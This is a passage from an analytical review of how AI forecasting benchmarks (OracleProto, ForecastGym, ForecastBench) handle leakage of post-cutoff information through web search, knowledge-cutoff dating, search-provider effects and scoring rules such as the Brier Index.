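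Murphy's second model also made mistakes. It flagged a page about the conflict in Ethiopia because one link on it had a title dated April 30, 2025, three days after the forecast date. Murphy counts this as a false alarm, since the page itself contained nothing new. The page would probably have scored 0 or 1 on El Lahib and colleagues' scale.

Ma and colleagues, who built OracleProto, did the best human check of the three. People confirmed all 137 leaks that the judge had flagged and found none in a sample of 1,000 results that it had passed. That sample is still compatible with a leak rate of up to about 0.3% among the 9,863 results that passed, or some 30 missed leaks, so the overall rate could be nearly 1.7%. For Murphy's 21 cases, chance alone gives a range of about 1.0% to 2.3%, even if the judge made no mistakes. All three published rates fall within that range.

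OracleProto also sets its cutoff one day before the recorded resolution date, and counts only facts from after the cutoff as leaks. One question asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix, with a resolution date of June 8. The search returned a race report from June 7 that named them. This gave the model the answer, but didn't count as a leak because the report wasn't from after the cutoff.

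The age of the questions and the model that writes the search queries also matter. OracleProto's questions resolved between March and September 2026, so the web pages about them had only months to change. Bridgewater tested questions from July 2024 about a year later. It found that the query-writing model mattered when it switched to GPT-OSS-120B.

A low rate per page can still affect many questions. Murphy's 21 flagged results were spread over 14 of the 76 questions that used web search, or 18%. If each result has a chance *r* of leaking, and leaks are independent, the chance that a question has at least one leak among *n* results is

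1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If each search result independently has a 1.5% chance of leaking information from after the cutoff date, the chance of at least one leak on a question is 14% with 10 results and 78% with 100. Real leaks tend to cluster on the same questions, which lowers these figures.

In El Lahib and colleagues' experiment on 93 questions, an average of 2.6 out of roughly 100 pages per question revealed the answer, and those pages alone nearly halved the Brier score. Only 41% of all the questions in the Google audit had any such page. If the average was similar for the other questions that had one, pages that revealed the answer made up about 1% of all the pages Google returned.

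To rank the three systems, someone would have to apply the same definition and judge to the search results each model read. Murphy and the OracleProto team both saved results that could be used for this, though OracleProto's records are incomplete. Bridgewater doesn't appear to have released any.

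## OracleProto: the same models scored under three information rules

El Lahib and colleagues measured how much leaks improve forecasts, but only on questions chosen because the answer had leaked. Ma and colleagues measured the effect of filtering across a whole question set. In the October 2026 version of *OracleProto*, four models answered the same 300 questions three times each under three conditions: no search, search with a date filter, and search with both that filter and a second model that removed later information. Adding the second filter lowered every model's score by at least 12.65 points out of 100. In the main test, which used both filters, all 27 model configurations scored within 11.0 points of each other.

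The experiment is good evidence that scores obtained under different filters can't be compared. It is weaker evidence of how much leakage inflates scores, because the content filter also removed legitimate information.

### Which questions a model may answer

The questions come from FutureX-Past, an archive of resolved questions from the live benchmark FutureX. Of the 300 questions, 109 have two possible answers, 154 have more than two options but only one correct answer, and 37 can have several correct answers.

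A model may answer a question only if

κ ≤ χ < τ,

where κ is the model's cutoff, χ is the forecast date and τ is the resolution date. OracleProto sets the forecast date one day before resolution. A model with a cutoff of March 5 can therefore answer a question that resolves on March 6, but not one that resolves on March 5. The software sets aside questions that break this rule instead of counting them as wrong. No configuration lost any questions in the main test, since 27 configurations answering 300 questions three times gives 24,300 forecasts, the number the team reports.

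The one-day gap makes this a test of very short-term forecasting. In April, Ma and colleagues released a first set of 80 questions. One asks which of seven teams will win a college basketball tournament. It resolved on March 14, so a model could read about games up to March 13, when most of the teams would already have been eliminated. Scores on such questions provide little evidence of how well a model forecasts events months away.

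The prompt in that release also gives the approximate date on which the event "resolved". An early date can give away the answer, as with the question about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday.

### Cutoffs that are really release dates

Ma and colleagues describe κ as the developer's disclosed cutoff, but the dates they recorded for three well-known models are about half a year later than the dates the developers disclosed.

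| Model | Developer's stated date | Date recorded in OracleProto |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 31, 2025 | March 5, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | February 4, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | February 17, 2026 |

The stated dates come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page and an Anthropic help page. The recorded dates match the models' release dates where these are easy to check. LLM Reference's *GPT-5.4 on OpenAI API* gives March 5 as the release date, and gu-log's blog post *Claude Sonnet 4.6 Is Here* (2026) appeared on February 17.

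The first version of the paper, from May 2026, has the same pattern. It gives an exact training cutoff date for each of six models, such as January 27 for Kimi K2.5 and February 11 for GLM 5. When a developer disclosed only the month, the team's rule was to use the last day of that month, but none of the six dates is the last day of a month.

Release dates are the safer choice. gu-log lists August 2025 as Sonnet 4.6's "reliable knowledge" date and January 2026 as the end of its training data. If that is right, using the date on Anthropic's help page would let in questions from five months that the training data cover. Release dates also work for models whose developers publish no cutoff. Using them didn't change which of the 300 questions counted, because every configuration passed even this stricter test. But release dates shouldn't be labeled as knowledge cutoffs. A researcher who used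 GPT-5.4's release date as its cutoff would assume that the training data included six months of news that they probably didn't.

The strict rule also limits how long the questions remain useful. In a table comparing benchmarks, Ma and colleagues credit OracleProto with questions that remain valid for newer models without new data. But all 300 had resolved by September 2026, so a model released in October could answer none of them under the release-date rule. GPT-6 Astra, introduced on September 3, could answer only those from the last few weeks. A model that is already out gains usable questions as more events resolve, but each new model starts with almost none.

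### Keeping the search in the past

The tested model can write search queries but can't choose the dates they cover, because in the first version the search tool accepts only the text of a query. The evaluation software adds the end date to each query and sends it to Tavily, a search service for AI systems. The software also rejects models whose names show that they have built-in web browsing. OracleProto warns that some providers may still run hidden searches, and considers models with search that can't be turned off unsuitable for the test.

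A second language model then checks each search result for information from after the forecast date. It receives the title, web address, publication date, text and cutoff date, but not the question, the possible answers or the correct one. A filter with access to the correct answer could reveal it through its choice of which articles to remove. For example, if it removed every article suggesting that a candidate would win and kept every article suggesting a loss, the tested model would get a one-sided picture even without reading any later information.

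OracleProto's filter can't distinguish a decisive leak from a harmless one because it doesn't have access to the forecasting question. For example, a page about an election may mention a later football result in its sidebar. A judge with access to a question about the election could ignore the football result, but the filter can't. The first version removed the entire search result if the check found a problem, was inconclusive, or failed because of a technical error.

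### What the run record fixes

Ma and colleagues define a complete run by ten elements:

Run = (𝒟, M, κ, δ, T, C, R, Ψ, φ, Γ)

| Symbol | Meaning | October test |
|---|---|---|
| 𝒟 | Questions, answers and resolution dates | 300 questions |
| M | Model under test | One of 27 configurations |
| κ | Model's cutoff | Varies by model |
| δ | Time between forecast date and resolution | One day |
| T | Maximum number of steps | 6 |
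| C | Maximum number of searches | 4, with five results each |
| R | Template that turns a question into a prompt | Same for every model |
| Ψ | Rule for finding the answer in the model's reply | Same for every model |
| φ | Rule for converting answers to standard labels | Same for every model |
| Γ | Rule for combining results into one score | Weighted by question type |

The software also stores fingerprints of the question file, the prompt template and the filter's instructions. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one character in the file changes. Another team can therefore confirm that it is using the same questions and instructions. The team can also rebuild each question's prompt and recompute the scores from the saved replies.

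Fingerprints don't prevent mistakes in the written account. The main text of the paper's first version gives limits of six steps and four searches, while an appendix table for the same run gives twelve and eight. Anyone rerunning that test would need the saved settings to know which limits the software applied.

The ten elements of the run record do not include the evidence the model read. The software saves the conversation with the tested model by default, so an outsider with that file could see which search results reached the model. But a new run searches a web that has changed. If more of the old pages now contain later information, the content filter removes more of them and the model has less to read. The score could fall for this reason alone, even if every element of the run record stayed the same. Fixed document collections avoid this problem.

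The models' answers also vary between attempts at the same question. In the first version's test, Kimi K2.5 answered 80% of the questions correctly at least once in three attempts, but only 30% correctly in all three.

Even within one test, the models don't all read the same evidence, because each writes its own queries. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and say the score measures the model together with the surrounding system. They leave separating the two to other research.

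### A score without probabilities

OracleProto asks for an answer instead of a probability. On questions with one correct option, the model gets full credit for choosing it and nothing otherwise. On questions with several correct options, the October version uses an F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct options chosen, FP the number of wrong options chosen and FN the number of correct options missed.

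Earlier versions of OracleProto scored questions with more than one correct option differently, and the same mistake can get very different credit under the three rules. The instructions released with the 80 questions require an exact match. The May paper's main score gives partial credit for an incomplete answer, but none if the model chooses any wrong option. For example, one of the 80 questions asks which films will win multiple Oscars, and four films did. An answer naming only three of them would get no credit under the released instructions but partial credit under the May paper's main score.

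| Answer | Exact match | May paper | October paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the four films | 0 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| All four films and one wrong one | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |

The prompt released in April told models that an answer with any extra or missing option would score zero. A cautious model might have answered differently if the prompt had mentioned partial credit.

The weighting of question types can also change the ranking. In the May version, yes/no questions and questions with two named options, such as two teams, each made up 15% of the total score. There were 37 yes/no questions but only three with two named options, so each of those three counted about twelve times as much as a yes/no question. Qwen3.5-Flash got one of its nine attempts at those three questions wrong, which lowered its score by 1.7 points. The six models' scores spanned only 5.2 points, and without that mistake Qwen3.5-Flash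 would have finished ahead of GLM 5 instead of about one point behind.

The October version has more questions, but its score still weights the question types, so a score of 60 doesn't mean the model answered 60% of the questions correctly. October scores also can't be compared with May scores, because the May version used different questions and scoring rules.

No formula can convert these scores into Brier scores, because an answer of Yes doesn't show how confident the model was. If every answer were treated as 100% confident, a model that answers 60% of yes/no questions correctly would get a Brier score of 0.40. That is worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%, even though the model's actual probabilities might have been sensible. The software can also collect probabilities, but the team turned this option off for the May test, so Brier scores for those runs would require new forecasts.

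### The controlled comparison

The comparison kept the questions and scoring the same and changed only the information available to the four models. In one condition, the models had no search and relied on their training alone. In the other two, they also received search results, which passed through one filter in one condition and two in the other.

With the date filter alone, a Doubao model from ByteDance scored 73.44 and a Qwen model from Alibaba scored 72.03, as calculated from the paper's figures. The content filter lowered every model's score by at least 12.65 points, so these two scored no more than about 61 and 59 with it. Chance is unlikely to explain drops this large. For scores near 60 on 300 questions, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is at most about four points, and probably less because both conditions used the same questions.

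The scores of the 27 configurations span 11.0 points, less than the smallest gain measured from using only a date filter, 12.65 points. If a researcher tested the lowest-scoring configuration with only a date filter while everyone else used both filters, a gain of that size would move it from last place to first. Two papers that both describe their search as "date-filtered" could therefore rank the same models in opposite orders if only one also checked the content of the pages.

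However, the 11.0-point range depends on which models the team chose. All were recent, and some of the 27 configurations were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. A much weaker model would have widened the range, perhaps beyond 12.65 points. The filter comparison covered only four models, so the others might have gained more or less from unfiltered pages. The result shows that search rules can matter more than the differences among current models that benchmarks are meant to detect, but it doesn't prove that search rules always matter more than the choice of model.

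### What else the content filter removed

Some of the 12.65-point drop in scores may come from the models having less to read, so it isn't necessarily the minimum benefit from leaked information. The content filter kept only about 40–43% of the search results. A model that used all four searches could receive up to 20 results under the date filter, but only about eight of those would remain after the content filter, and it couldn't run extra searches to replace the rest.

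The filter could remove legitimate evidence because its instructions in the first version treated scheduled and even speculative future events as leaks. One of the 80 questions asks whether US inflation for January 2026 was above 2.9%, with a resolution date of March 13. An article from early March might have mentioned that the government would publish the figure on March 13 and that economists expected 2.8%. Anyone could have read this before the forecast date, and a good forecaster would have used it, but the instructions required the filter to remove the article.

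The October audit, which found a leakage rate of 1.37%, would have counted such an article as legitimate evidence because its definition of a leak excludes schedules and predictions. The low rate shows that the filter let few leaks through, but it doesn't show how many of the removed results were leaks.

Changes between the versions suggest that the definition of a leak matters a great deal. For the May paper, two authors checked 270 search results that had passed the date filter and labelled 238 (88%) as leaks. The content filter would have kept 34, about 13%. In the October version, it kept more than three times that share. The questions and models had also changed, so the stricter definition may not explain the whole difference.

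Leakage probably still accounts for a substantial part of the gap. The forecasts were made only a day before resolution, so a page updated shortly afterwards could easily contain the answer, and El Lahib and colleagues found large improvements when their model read such pages. But the gap isn't an exact measure of leakage's effect, or even a strict upper limit on it, because removing irrelevant or misleading pages may have helped the models and so hidden some of the benefit they had gained from leaks.

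A fourth condition, in which the software removes as many results per question as the filter did but picks them at random, could help separate these effects. If scores fell by only two or three points, most of the 12.65-point gap would have to come from which results the filter removed rather than how many. People could then check the results the filter removed, return the legitimate ones to the models, and measure how much of the loss the models recovered.

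That last step requires the text of the removed results. The audit fields that Ma and colleagues describe in the first version include each result's publication date and the filter's decision on it, but not its text.

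## ForecastGym: the same questions seen through four search providers

OracleProto's second filter had to detect pages containing information from after the forecast date. *ForecastGym*, from November 2026, avoids this problem by saving search results before the outcome exists. Tao and colleagues recorded what four commercial search providers returned for 150 open questions, waited for the questions to resolve, and then gave the saved results to language models. Because every model can read the same results, a researcher can change the model or the provider and keep everything else the same.

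Changing the search provider moved one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while four models given the same provider's results scored within 0.027 of each other. Both figures depend heavily on a single outlier. They are good evidence that the choice of provider can matter a lot, but weak evidence that it usually matters more than the choice of model.

### Recording what each provider returned

The questions came from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, and all were due to close within two weeks. Over 90% of the candidate questions on each site were about sports, so the team set quotas for other subjects. Even so, 109 of the 150 it chose were about sports or culture.

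Collection began on September 14, 2026. Every two days, a language model wrote up to four search queries for each question: one about the rule and source that would settle it, one about the latest news, one about how often similar events happen, and one about why the likely outcome might not occur. The software sent these queries to all four providers. Serper returns Google's ranked results, while Exa searches its own index by meaning rather than keywords. Tavily and Parallel design their services for AI agents and return page text or excerpts relevant to the query. If a provider's results left a gap, the language model wrote up to two follow-up queries for that provider alone.

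The team stopped collecting search results for a question at its deadline, the start of the event, or settlement, whichever came first. If the software missed a collection time, the team left a gap in the record because a later search could have returned newer information.

The first batch contains about 131,000 search results, grouped into 614 *evidence states*. Each evidence state holds the search results for one question at one collection time. The 14,377 search requests cost about $130, so other teams could afford to repeat the exercise on new questions.

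The four providers returned mostly different pages. For one question at one time, each provider returned 39 to 45 web addresses on average, and the four together returned 133 distinct addresses. With no overlap, the total would have been about 170. Four in five addresses came from only one provider. Some of the difference arose because follow-up queries, which made up about a third of all requests, differed between providers. The results also changed quickly, and 71% of the addresses at a question's second collection were new.

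### Replaying the record

In a replay, a model reads one provider's results in the order in which the team collected them and makes a forecast at each step. Tao and colleagues write the forecast at time *t* as

*pₜ* = *f*(*q*, *Eₜ*⁽ᵏ⁾, *Mₜ₋₁*),

where *f* is the model, *q* is the question, *Eₜ*⁽ᵏ⁾ is what provider *k* returned at that time, and *Mₜ₋₁* is what the model kept from earlier steps. To measure the effect of the provider, the team changes only *k* and compares the Brier scores on the same questions.

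The team can also test memory this way, which is hard in a live evaluation because the evidence arrives only once. Normally, a model keeps its previous forecast, its reasons and some short notes. When the team ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash without any of these, its forecasts moved almost twice as far from one step to the next, and its average score worsened slightly, from 0.228 to 0.237. But notes can preserve a mistake. Before Norway's central bank raised interest rates in September, all four models relied on notes about softer inflation and lowered their estimates of the chance of a rise, even as the market price went up.

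### Why retrieval time is safer than a page's date

If the software saved a page on September 20, the saved text can't contain the result of a game played on September 21, whatever the page's printed date. The time of retrieval therefore sets a firm limit on what the text can reveal, whereas a date filter has to rely on the printed date or the search provider's guess.

ForecastGym's records show that publication dates are unreliable. Only 36.8% of the saved documents had one, so a filter that required a date would have removed nearly two-thirds of them. Of the documents with a date, 6.7% were dated after the software retrieved them. Most of these were previews and score pages that used the date of the upcoming event, and websites later rewrite such pages with the result.

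Saving the results also preserves the provider's original ranking, which prevents the ranking leakage that Paleka and colleagues described. As an extra precaution, the replay software hides pages dated after the collection time, even though their saved text is safe.

A model may have learned the outcomes in training regardless of when the search results were retrieved, so Tao and colleagues also apply the release-date rule, evaluating a model only on batches that opened after its release. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came out on September 29, after the first batch had resolved, so the team tested it but left it out of the ranking. Without search results it scored 0.266, which gives no sign that it had learned the outcomes.

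### Repeating the searches after resolution

To test what would have happened if it had waited, the team repeated two queries from each question's last collection after 60 of the questions had settled. One query was about the latest news and the other about reasons for a different outcome. The team ran both once without a date limit and once with the provider's own date filter, except on Parallel, whose only date filter was unsuitable because it keeps pages published *after* a given date.

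A language model with access to the outcome flagged any result containing information from after the original collection. Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from the live results and from the date-filtered ones.

| Search results | Results flagged as leaks | Questions with the outcome nearly stated | Gemini's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved live | 3% | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, later, no filter | 42% | 87% | Not tested |
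| Tavily, later, date filter | 18% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, later, no filter | 31% | 90% | Not tested |
| Exa, later, date filter | 27% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, later, no filter | 32% | 73% | Not tested |
| Serper, later, date filter | 17% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Parallel, later, no filter | 37% | 90% | Not tested |

Exa's filter barely helped because it let through every page without a date, and those pages made up 61% of its results. Serper's filter still let through some pages dated after the limit. Tavily's results come without dates, so users can't check whether its filter works.

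These leaks could reverse a paper's conclusion. Gemini scored 0.080 with Exa's filtered results. On all 144 settled questions, it scored 0.218 with live results from Tavily, while the market price at the last collection scored 0.176. A researcher who ran only the backtest with Exa's date filter might have reported that Gemini easily beat the market, when it was clearly behind with live search.

The judge also flagged 3% of the live results, although they could not contain later information. Most of these flags were for facts that were already public, such as a film or album's review score that had already passed the question's threshold. Others were mistakes, such as flagging an article about an earlier game. The 3% therefore estimates how often the judge raises a false alarm. If it did so equally often on Tavily's filtered results, the true leakage rate there was about 15% instead of 18%.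 El Lahib and colleagues had no such control in their audit of Google and DuckDuckGo and relied on human-labelled pages.

The improvement for Serper, from 0.224 to 0.194, was not statistically significant. But 0.224 is the score with live results from Tavily, and Gemini forecasts worse with live results from Serper. The benefit from leaks would probably look larger if the baseline used live Serper results for the same 60 questions.

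### Four providers against four models

For the main comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast every question using each provider's live results, and three other models forecast them using Tavily's. The scores below are for the last forecast on each question.

| Provider, read by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Brier score | Model, reading Tavily's results | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.212 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 |
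| Exa | 0.213 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 |
| Tavily | 0.218 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 |
| Serper | 0.255 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 |

The best and worst providers differ by 0.043, and the best and worst models by 0.027. Tao and colleagues conclude that differences between search sources can exceed differences between models. These figures support that, but each column has three nearly equal scores and one poor one. The range falls to 0.006 for providers without Serper and to 0.003 for models without Claude Sonnet 5. Serper was the only provider significantly worse than Tavily, and the three best models didn't differ significantly from each other. A team that had left out Serper would have concluded that the choice of model matters more than the choice of provider.

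The result also depends on which forecasts are scored. If the score averages all of a question's forecasts instead of using only the last, the range for providers shrinks to 0.024. The range for models, judging by how far each trailed the market, is also 0.024. The paper doesn't test whether the difference between 0.043 and 0.027 could be due to chance.

It is unclear why Serper did so badly. It had the lowest share of relevant results, at 42%, compared with 51–66% for the others. It was also the cheapest, at $1 per 1,000 requests, compared with $5 to $16 for the others. But the team counted a result as relevant if its title and snippet contained at least a third of the question's main words, which favors longer snippets. The models also couldn't open pages, so they had only the text that the provider returned. If Serper's problem was short snippets, it might do much better in a system that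 fetches whole pages.

All four models were less accurate than the market price, and even a blend that gave the market 80% of the weight scored slightly worse than the market alone. Without search results, every model scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. These results don't show how well the models would forecast if they could choose their own searches, which most forecasting systems allow.

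### Whether the provider changes the ranking of models

Tao and colleagues also had all four models make the last forecast for each question without memory, once with Tavily's results and once with Exa's. All four scored better with Exa, but only Claude Sonnet 5 improved significantly, which brought it close to the others.

The order of the models changed too. The team measured a Kendall's τ of 0 between the two rankings, on a scale from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. A τ of 0 means that as many pairs of models swapped places as kept their order, so three of the six pairs formed by the four models swapped.

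This is little evidence that rankings generally depend on the provider, because it covers only four models. If the models were equally good and chance alone set both orders, a three–three split would be the most likely result, with a probability of one in four. The three best models were nearly tied on Tavily's results, so small random changes could easily reorder them. The team also calls the evidence for a ranking effect limited.

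Claude Sonnet 5's improvement may be related to its trouble with undated pages. On a question about whether the Philadelphia Eagles would beat the Tennessee Titans, it mistook undated pages about a 2018 win for news of the upcoming game, while the other three models read the same pages correctly. Tavily gives no publication dates, while Exa gives them for 39% of its results, so missing dates might explain part of Claude's poor score with Tavily. The team could test this by removing the dates from Exa's results and running the models again.

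### Other tests of search providers

The difference of 0.043 is about ten times the 0.0042 difference that *AIA Forecaster* reported between its two unnamed providers. Metaculus found no consistent advantage for any provider over three seasons of live tournaments. ForecastGym's figures fit both results, because three of its four providers were nearly tied and one was much worse.

Search providers with similar average scores can also differ widely on individual questions. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, had GPT-5.4 answer 100 hard factual questions with each of three search providers. It got 25 right with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. It got only 10 right with every provider, but 44 right with at least one. Some of this variation may come from the model, since the study ran each question only once per provider. Still, the results suggest that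 a forecaster could gain from combining several providers, if it can tell which results to trust.

The provider's name alone may not fully describe a search setup. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran the same model and tools with several providers' search services and scored the answers to research questions out of 100. The scores ranged from 65 with Brave to 75 with Parallel's advanced setting, compared with 33 without search. But Parallel's cheapest setting scored 67, so the setting mattered almost as much as the provider. Artificial Analysis publishes the settings it used for each provider, and a forecasting paper could easily do the same.

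Exa's standard setting scored 74 in that test and Tavily's basic setting scored 66, a much clearer difference than ForecastGym found between the two providers. The tests used different settings and different tasks. Finding an obscure published fact is a different problem from finding clues about an event that hasn't happened yet.

### Queries that nobody recorded

A replay can return only what the team saved. Suppose a model reads that an album is selling well and then searches for daily streaming figures. If neither the planned queries nor the follow-ups covered those figures, the record probably doesn't contain them. Searching again after the question resolves would bring back the leaks that the live recording was meant to prevent.

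The models can search within the saved text. Tao and colleagues tested this with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by matching words. Gemini's last forecasts scored 0.249 this way, compared with 0.227 when it read everything saved so far, though the difference was not significant. Neither method gives the model access to anything outside the record.

This limit matters because missing information seems to be the models' main problem. The team examined 111 cases in which the models trailed the market by more than 0.1 in Brier score. A language model that had access to the outcome looked for a fact that would have improved the forecast and checked whether the forecaster had seen it. This reviewing model attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the forecaster never received as to information the forecaster misread. Often another provider had returned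 the missing fact, or nobody had searched for it.

In one case, every provider returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales for an album, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. The traders may have been following sales data that the search providers didn't index. A system that could query a sales tracker might have matched them, but a replay can't show that.

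The diagnosis has its own weaknesses. The judge was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was also one of the forecasters, so it may have missed misreadings that it would also make. Knowing the outcome also makes it easier to pick out the one fact that pointed the right way. One of the checks relied on the dates printed on pages saved later, the same kind of date that the paper shows to be unreliable.

ForecastGym is therefore a good test of how well models read evidence and update their forecasts, but not of how well they search. To compare two ways of writing queries, researchers would have to run both live on open questions and save the results of each.

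### What the release terms allow

Tao and colleagues call the batch a first release, but their paper gives no download link, repository or licence, and there doesn't appear to be a public copy. Outsiders can follow the protocol and reuse the forecasting instructions, which the paper prints in full. But they can't rerun the comparison of the four providers without the saved results, or recompute the difference of 0.043 without the forecasts.

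Search providers' terms could complicate a release. Tavily's *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid customers to distribute its services, but the definition of those services excludes search output, so the clause doesn't prevent a team from sharing saved results. Another clause forbids disclosing "any performance information or analysis relating to the Services". Read literally, it would forbid publishing a table that compares Tavily's Brier score with its competitors', unless the researchers had a separate agreement with the company.

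Parallel's *Customer Terms* count the output as the customer's intellectual property. Customers still may not be free to republish a news article that appears in the output, because the publisher may hold the copyright. Brave's *terms of service* are stricter and forbid customers to store search results or build a database of them, except for temporary storage needed to run their software. ForecastGym didn't use Brave, and it would have needed special permission to add Brave's results to its record.

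Selvam and Ghosh faced the same problem. They published their code, settings and derived results but withheld the search results and page text, citing provider policies and third-party rights. Tao and colleagues could release at least the questions, queries, web addresses, retrieval times and each model's forecasts. Outsiders could then recompute every score and test whether the gap between providers appears in different subsets of the questions, even if they couldn't give another model the same evidence.

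## ForecastBench: comparing private systems through stored forecasts

Neither Bridgewater nor the ForecastGym team appears to have released its individual forecasts, so outsiders can't compare either system with others on individual questions. ForecastBench, a live benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, makes such comparisons possible. It publishes every participant's forecasts a day after the deadline, even if the participant keeps its model, prompts and search results secret.

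Xu and colleagues decided against ranking systems across papers in their survey, partly because an audit of 12 benchmark papers had found large gaps in disclosure, including missing descriptions of the software around the models. Stored forecasts get around this problem because they can show which of two undisclosed systems was more accurate on the same questions. They rarely show why, as Murphy's comparison of his system with three leaderboard entries illustrates.

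### A round of questions

ForecastBench publishes 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the two types. Half the questions are *market questions* from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asked whether the US Centers for Disease Control would report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu before January 2026. The other half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from templates and public data series. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a given 30-day period than its average over the previous 360 days. Forecasters give one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, each for a different future date.

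Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds give the timetable in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. The institute draws the questions ten days before the forecast date and stores the market prices from that day. It releases the questions at midnight UTC on the forecast date, and teams must upload their forecasts before the day ends. They may use any method and don't have to share their code. The institute begins resolving the forecasts after 14 days and adds a new system to the main leaderboard after 50.

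Some market questions will stay open for years, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. In a conference presentation, ForecastBench (2025) described scoring open market questions against the crowd's latest forecast, which rewards a model for agreeing with the crowd. The April 2026 leaderboard that Murphy reproduces counts only resolved questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that these are mostly dataset questions and questions with short horizons.

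ForecastBench has three leaderboards. The tournament board allows search, extra training and any other aid, and its question file includes the market price. The baseline board tests models without tools or prices. The preliminary board ranks new systems on dataset questions alone, usually about ten days after submission. *The copier line* reports that the institute said it plans to retire the baseline board.

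### What anyone can download

The public files include the questions, forecasts, resolutions, estimated difficulty of each question and scoring code. *The copier line* used them to analyse 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions from 33 rounds. It also reproduced the superforecasters' published market score from the difficulty file and the code.

A system's forecast file must cover at least 95% of the questions for the system to appear on the leaderboard, and the software enters 50% for each missing forecast.

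The forecast files don't include the articles a system read, and outside teams don't have to publish their prompts or name their models. Some teams take part anonymously under names such as "red-lizard". An outsider can therefore recompute a private system's score but can't rerun the system.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Since systems join in different rounds, ForecastBench adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question:

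adjusted score = *bᵢ* − *γᵢ* + *γ̄*.

Here *bᵢ* is the forecaster's Brier score on question *i*, *γᵢ* is the question's difficulty and *γ̄* is the average difficulty. For market questions on the tournament board, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the forecast date.

Suppose one forecaster says 50% on a question the market prices at 60%, and the event doesn't happen. The forecaster scores 0.25 and the market price scores 0.36, a difference of −0.11. Another forecaster says 80% on a question the market prices at 90%, and the event happens. This forecaster scores 0.04 and the market price scores 0.01, a difference of +0.03. The second forecaster has the better raw score, but only the first beat the market, so the first ranks higher after the adjustment.

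For dataset questions, which have no market price, a statistical model called *two-way fixed effects* treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question. If most systems do badly on a question, the model treats the question as hard and reduces everyone's penalty for it.

*The copier line* reports that in the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by raw Brier score. But the adjustment assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. *The copier line* found that when the market's error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's error rises by only about two-thirds of a unit. A system that happened to get hard questions can therefore look somewhat better than it is. The distortion seems tiny for the superforecasters, about 0.0006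 compared with their lead of 0.0173 over the market.

### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the leaderboard switched from Brier scores to the *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A higher index is better. Perfect foresight scores 100, and always answering 50% scores 50. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes an index of 70, which means that the forecaster did as well as someone who always gave the correct answer a 70% chance, not that the forecaster got 70% of the questions right.

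Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was a proper score, then corrected this after two readers objected. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the error in percentage points, which rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects an index of 58 for reporting 70% and 70 for reporting 100%. The problem shrinks quickly when the square root is taken after averaging the squared errors over many questions. With ten independent questions, the forecast with the highest expected index is already very close to what the forecaster believes.

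The order of averaging and conversion also matters when a score combines market and dataset questions. ForecastBench averages the two Brier scores and then converts the average to an index. Murphy converts each score first and averages the two indexes. For example, a system with Brier scores of 0.01 on market questions and 0.16 on dataset questions has a worse average Brier score than a system with 0.04 and 0.12 (0.085 against 0.080), but a better average index by Murphy's method (75.0 against 72.7).

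Adjusted indexes from different dates aren't comparable either. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions once, in July 2024. Their index on market questions was 80.3 in April 2026 and 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. *The copier line* traces the drop to *γ̄*, the average question difficulty. Newly resolved questions had raised it by 37%, which lowered everyone's index. Anyone who quotes a leaderboard score in a paper therefore needs to give the date and, ideally, save the file.

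### The standings

On April 20, 2026, the superforecasters' median forecast still led the tournament board with a score of 70.9. Cassi AI's system scored 67.9, and an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 67.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 67.8, about the same as the best systems with search, although it used no search and only answered a prompt that included the market price.

Three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi had the top AI system, whose difference from the superforecasters had a *p*-value of 0.41. It ranked above them on market questions alone, and by August 11 it led 76.6 to 75.6 on those questions. On the preliminary board, which covers only dataset questions,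 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead.

This parity is an estimate, because no current system has answered the same questions as the superforecasters. The comparison relies on market prices and on older models that answered questions in overlapping periods. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' employer, objects that the comparison measures improving systems against a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The institute acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026 but doesn't appear to have published results by early December.

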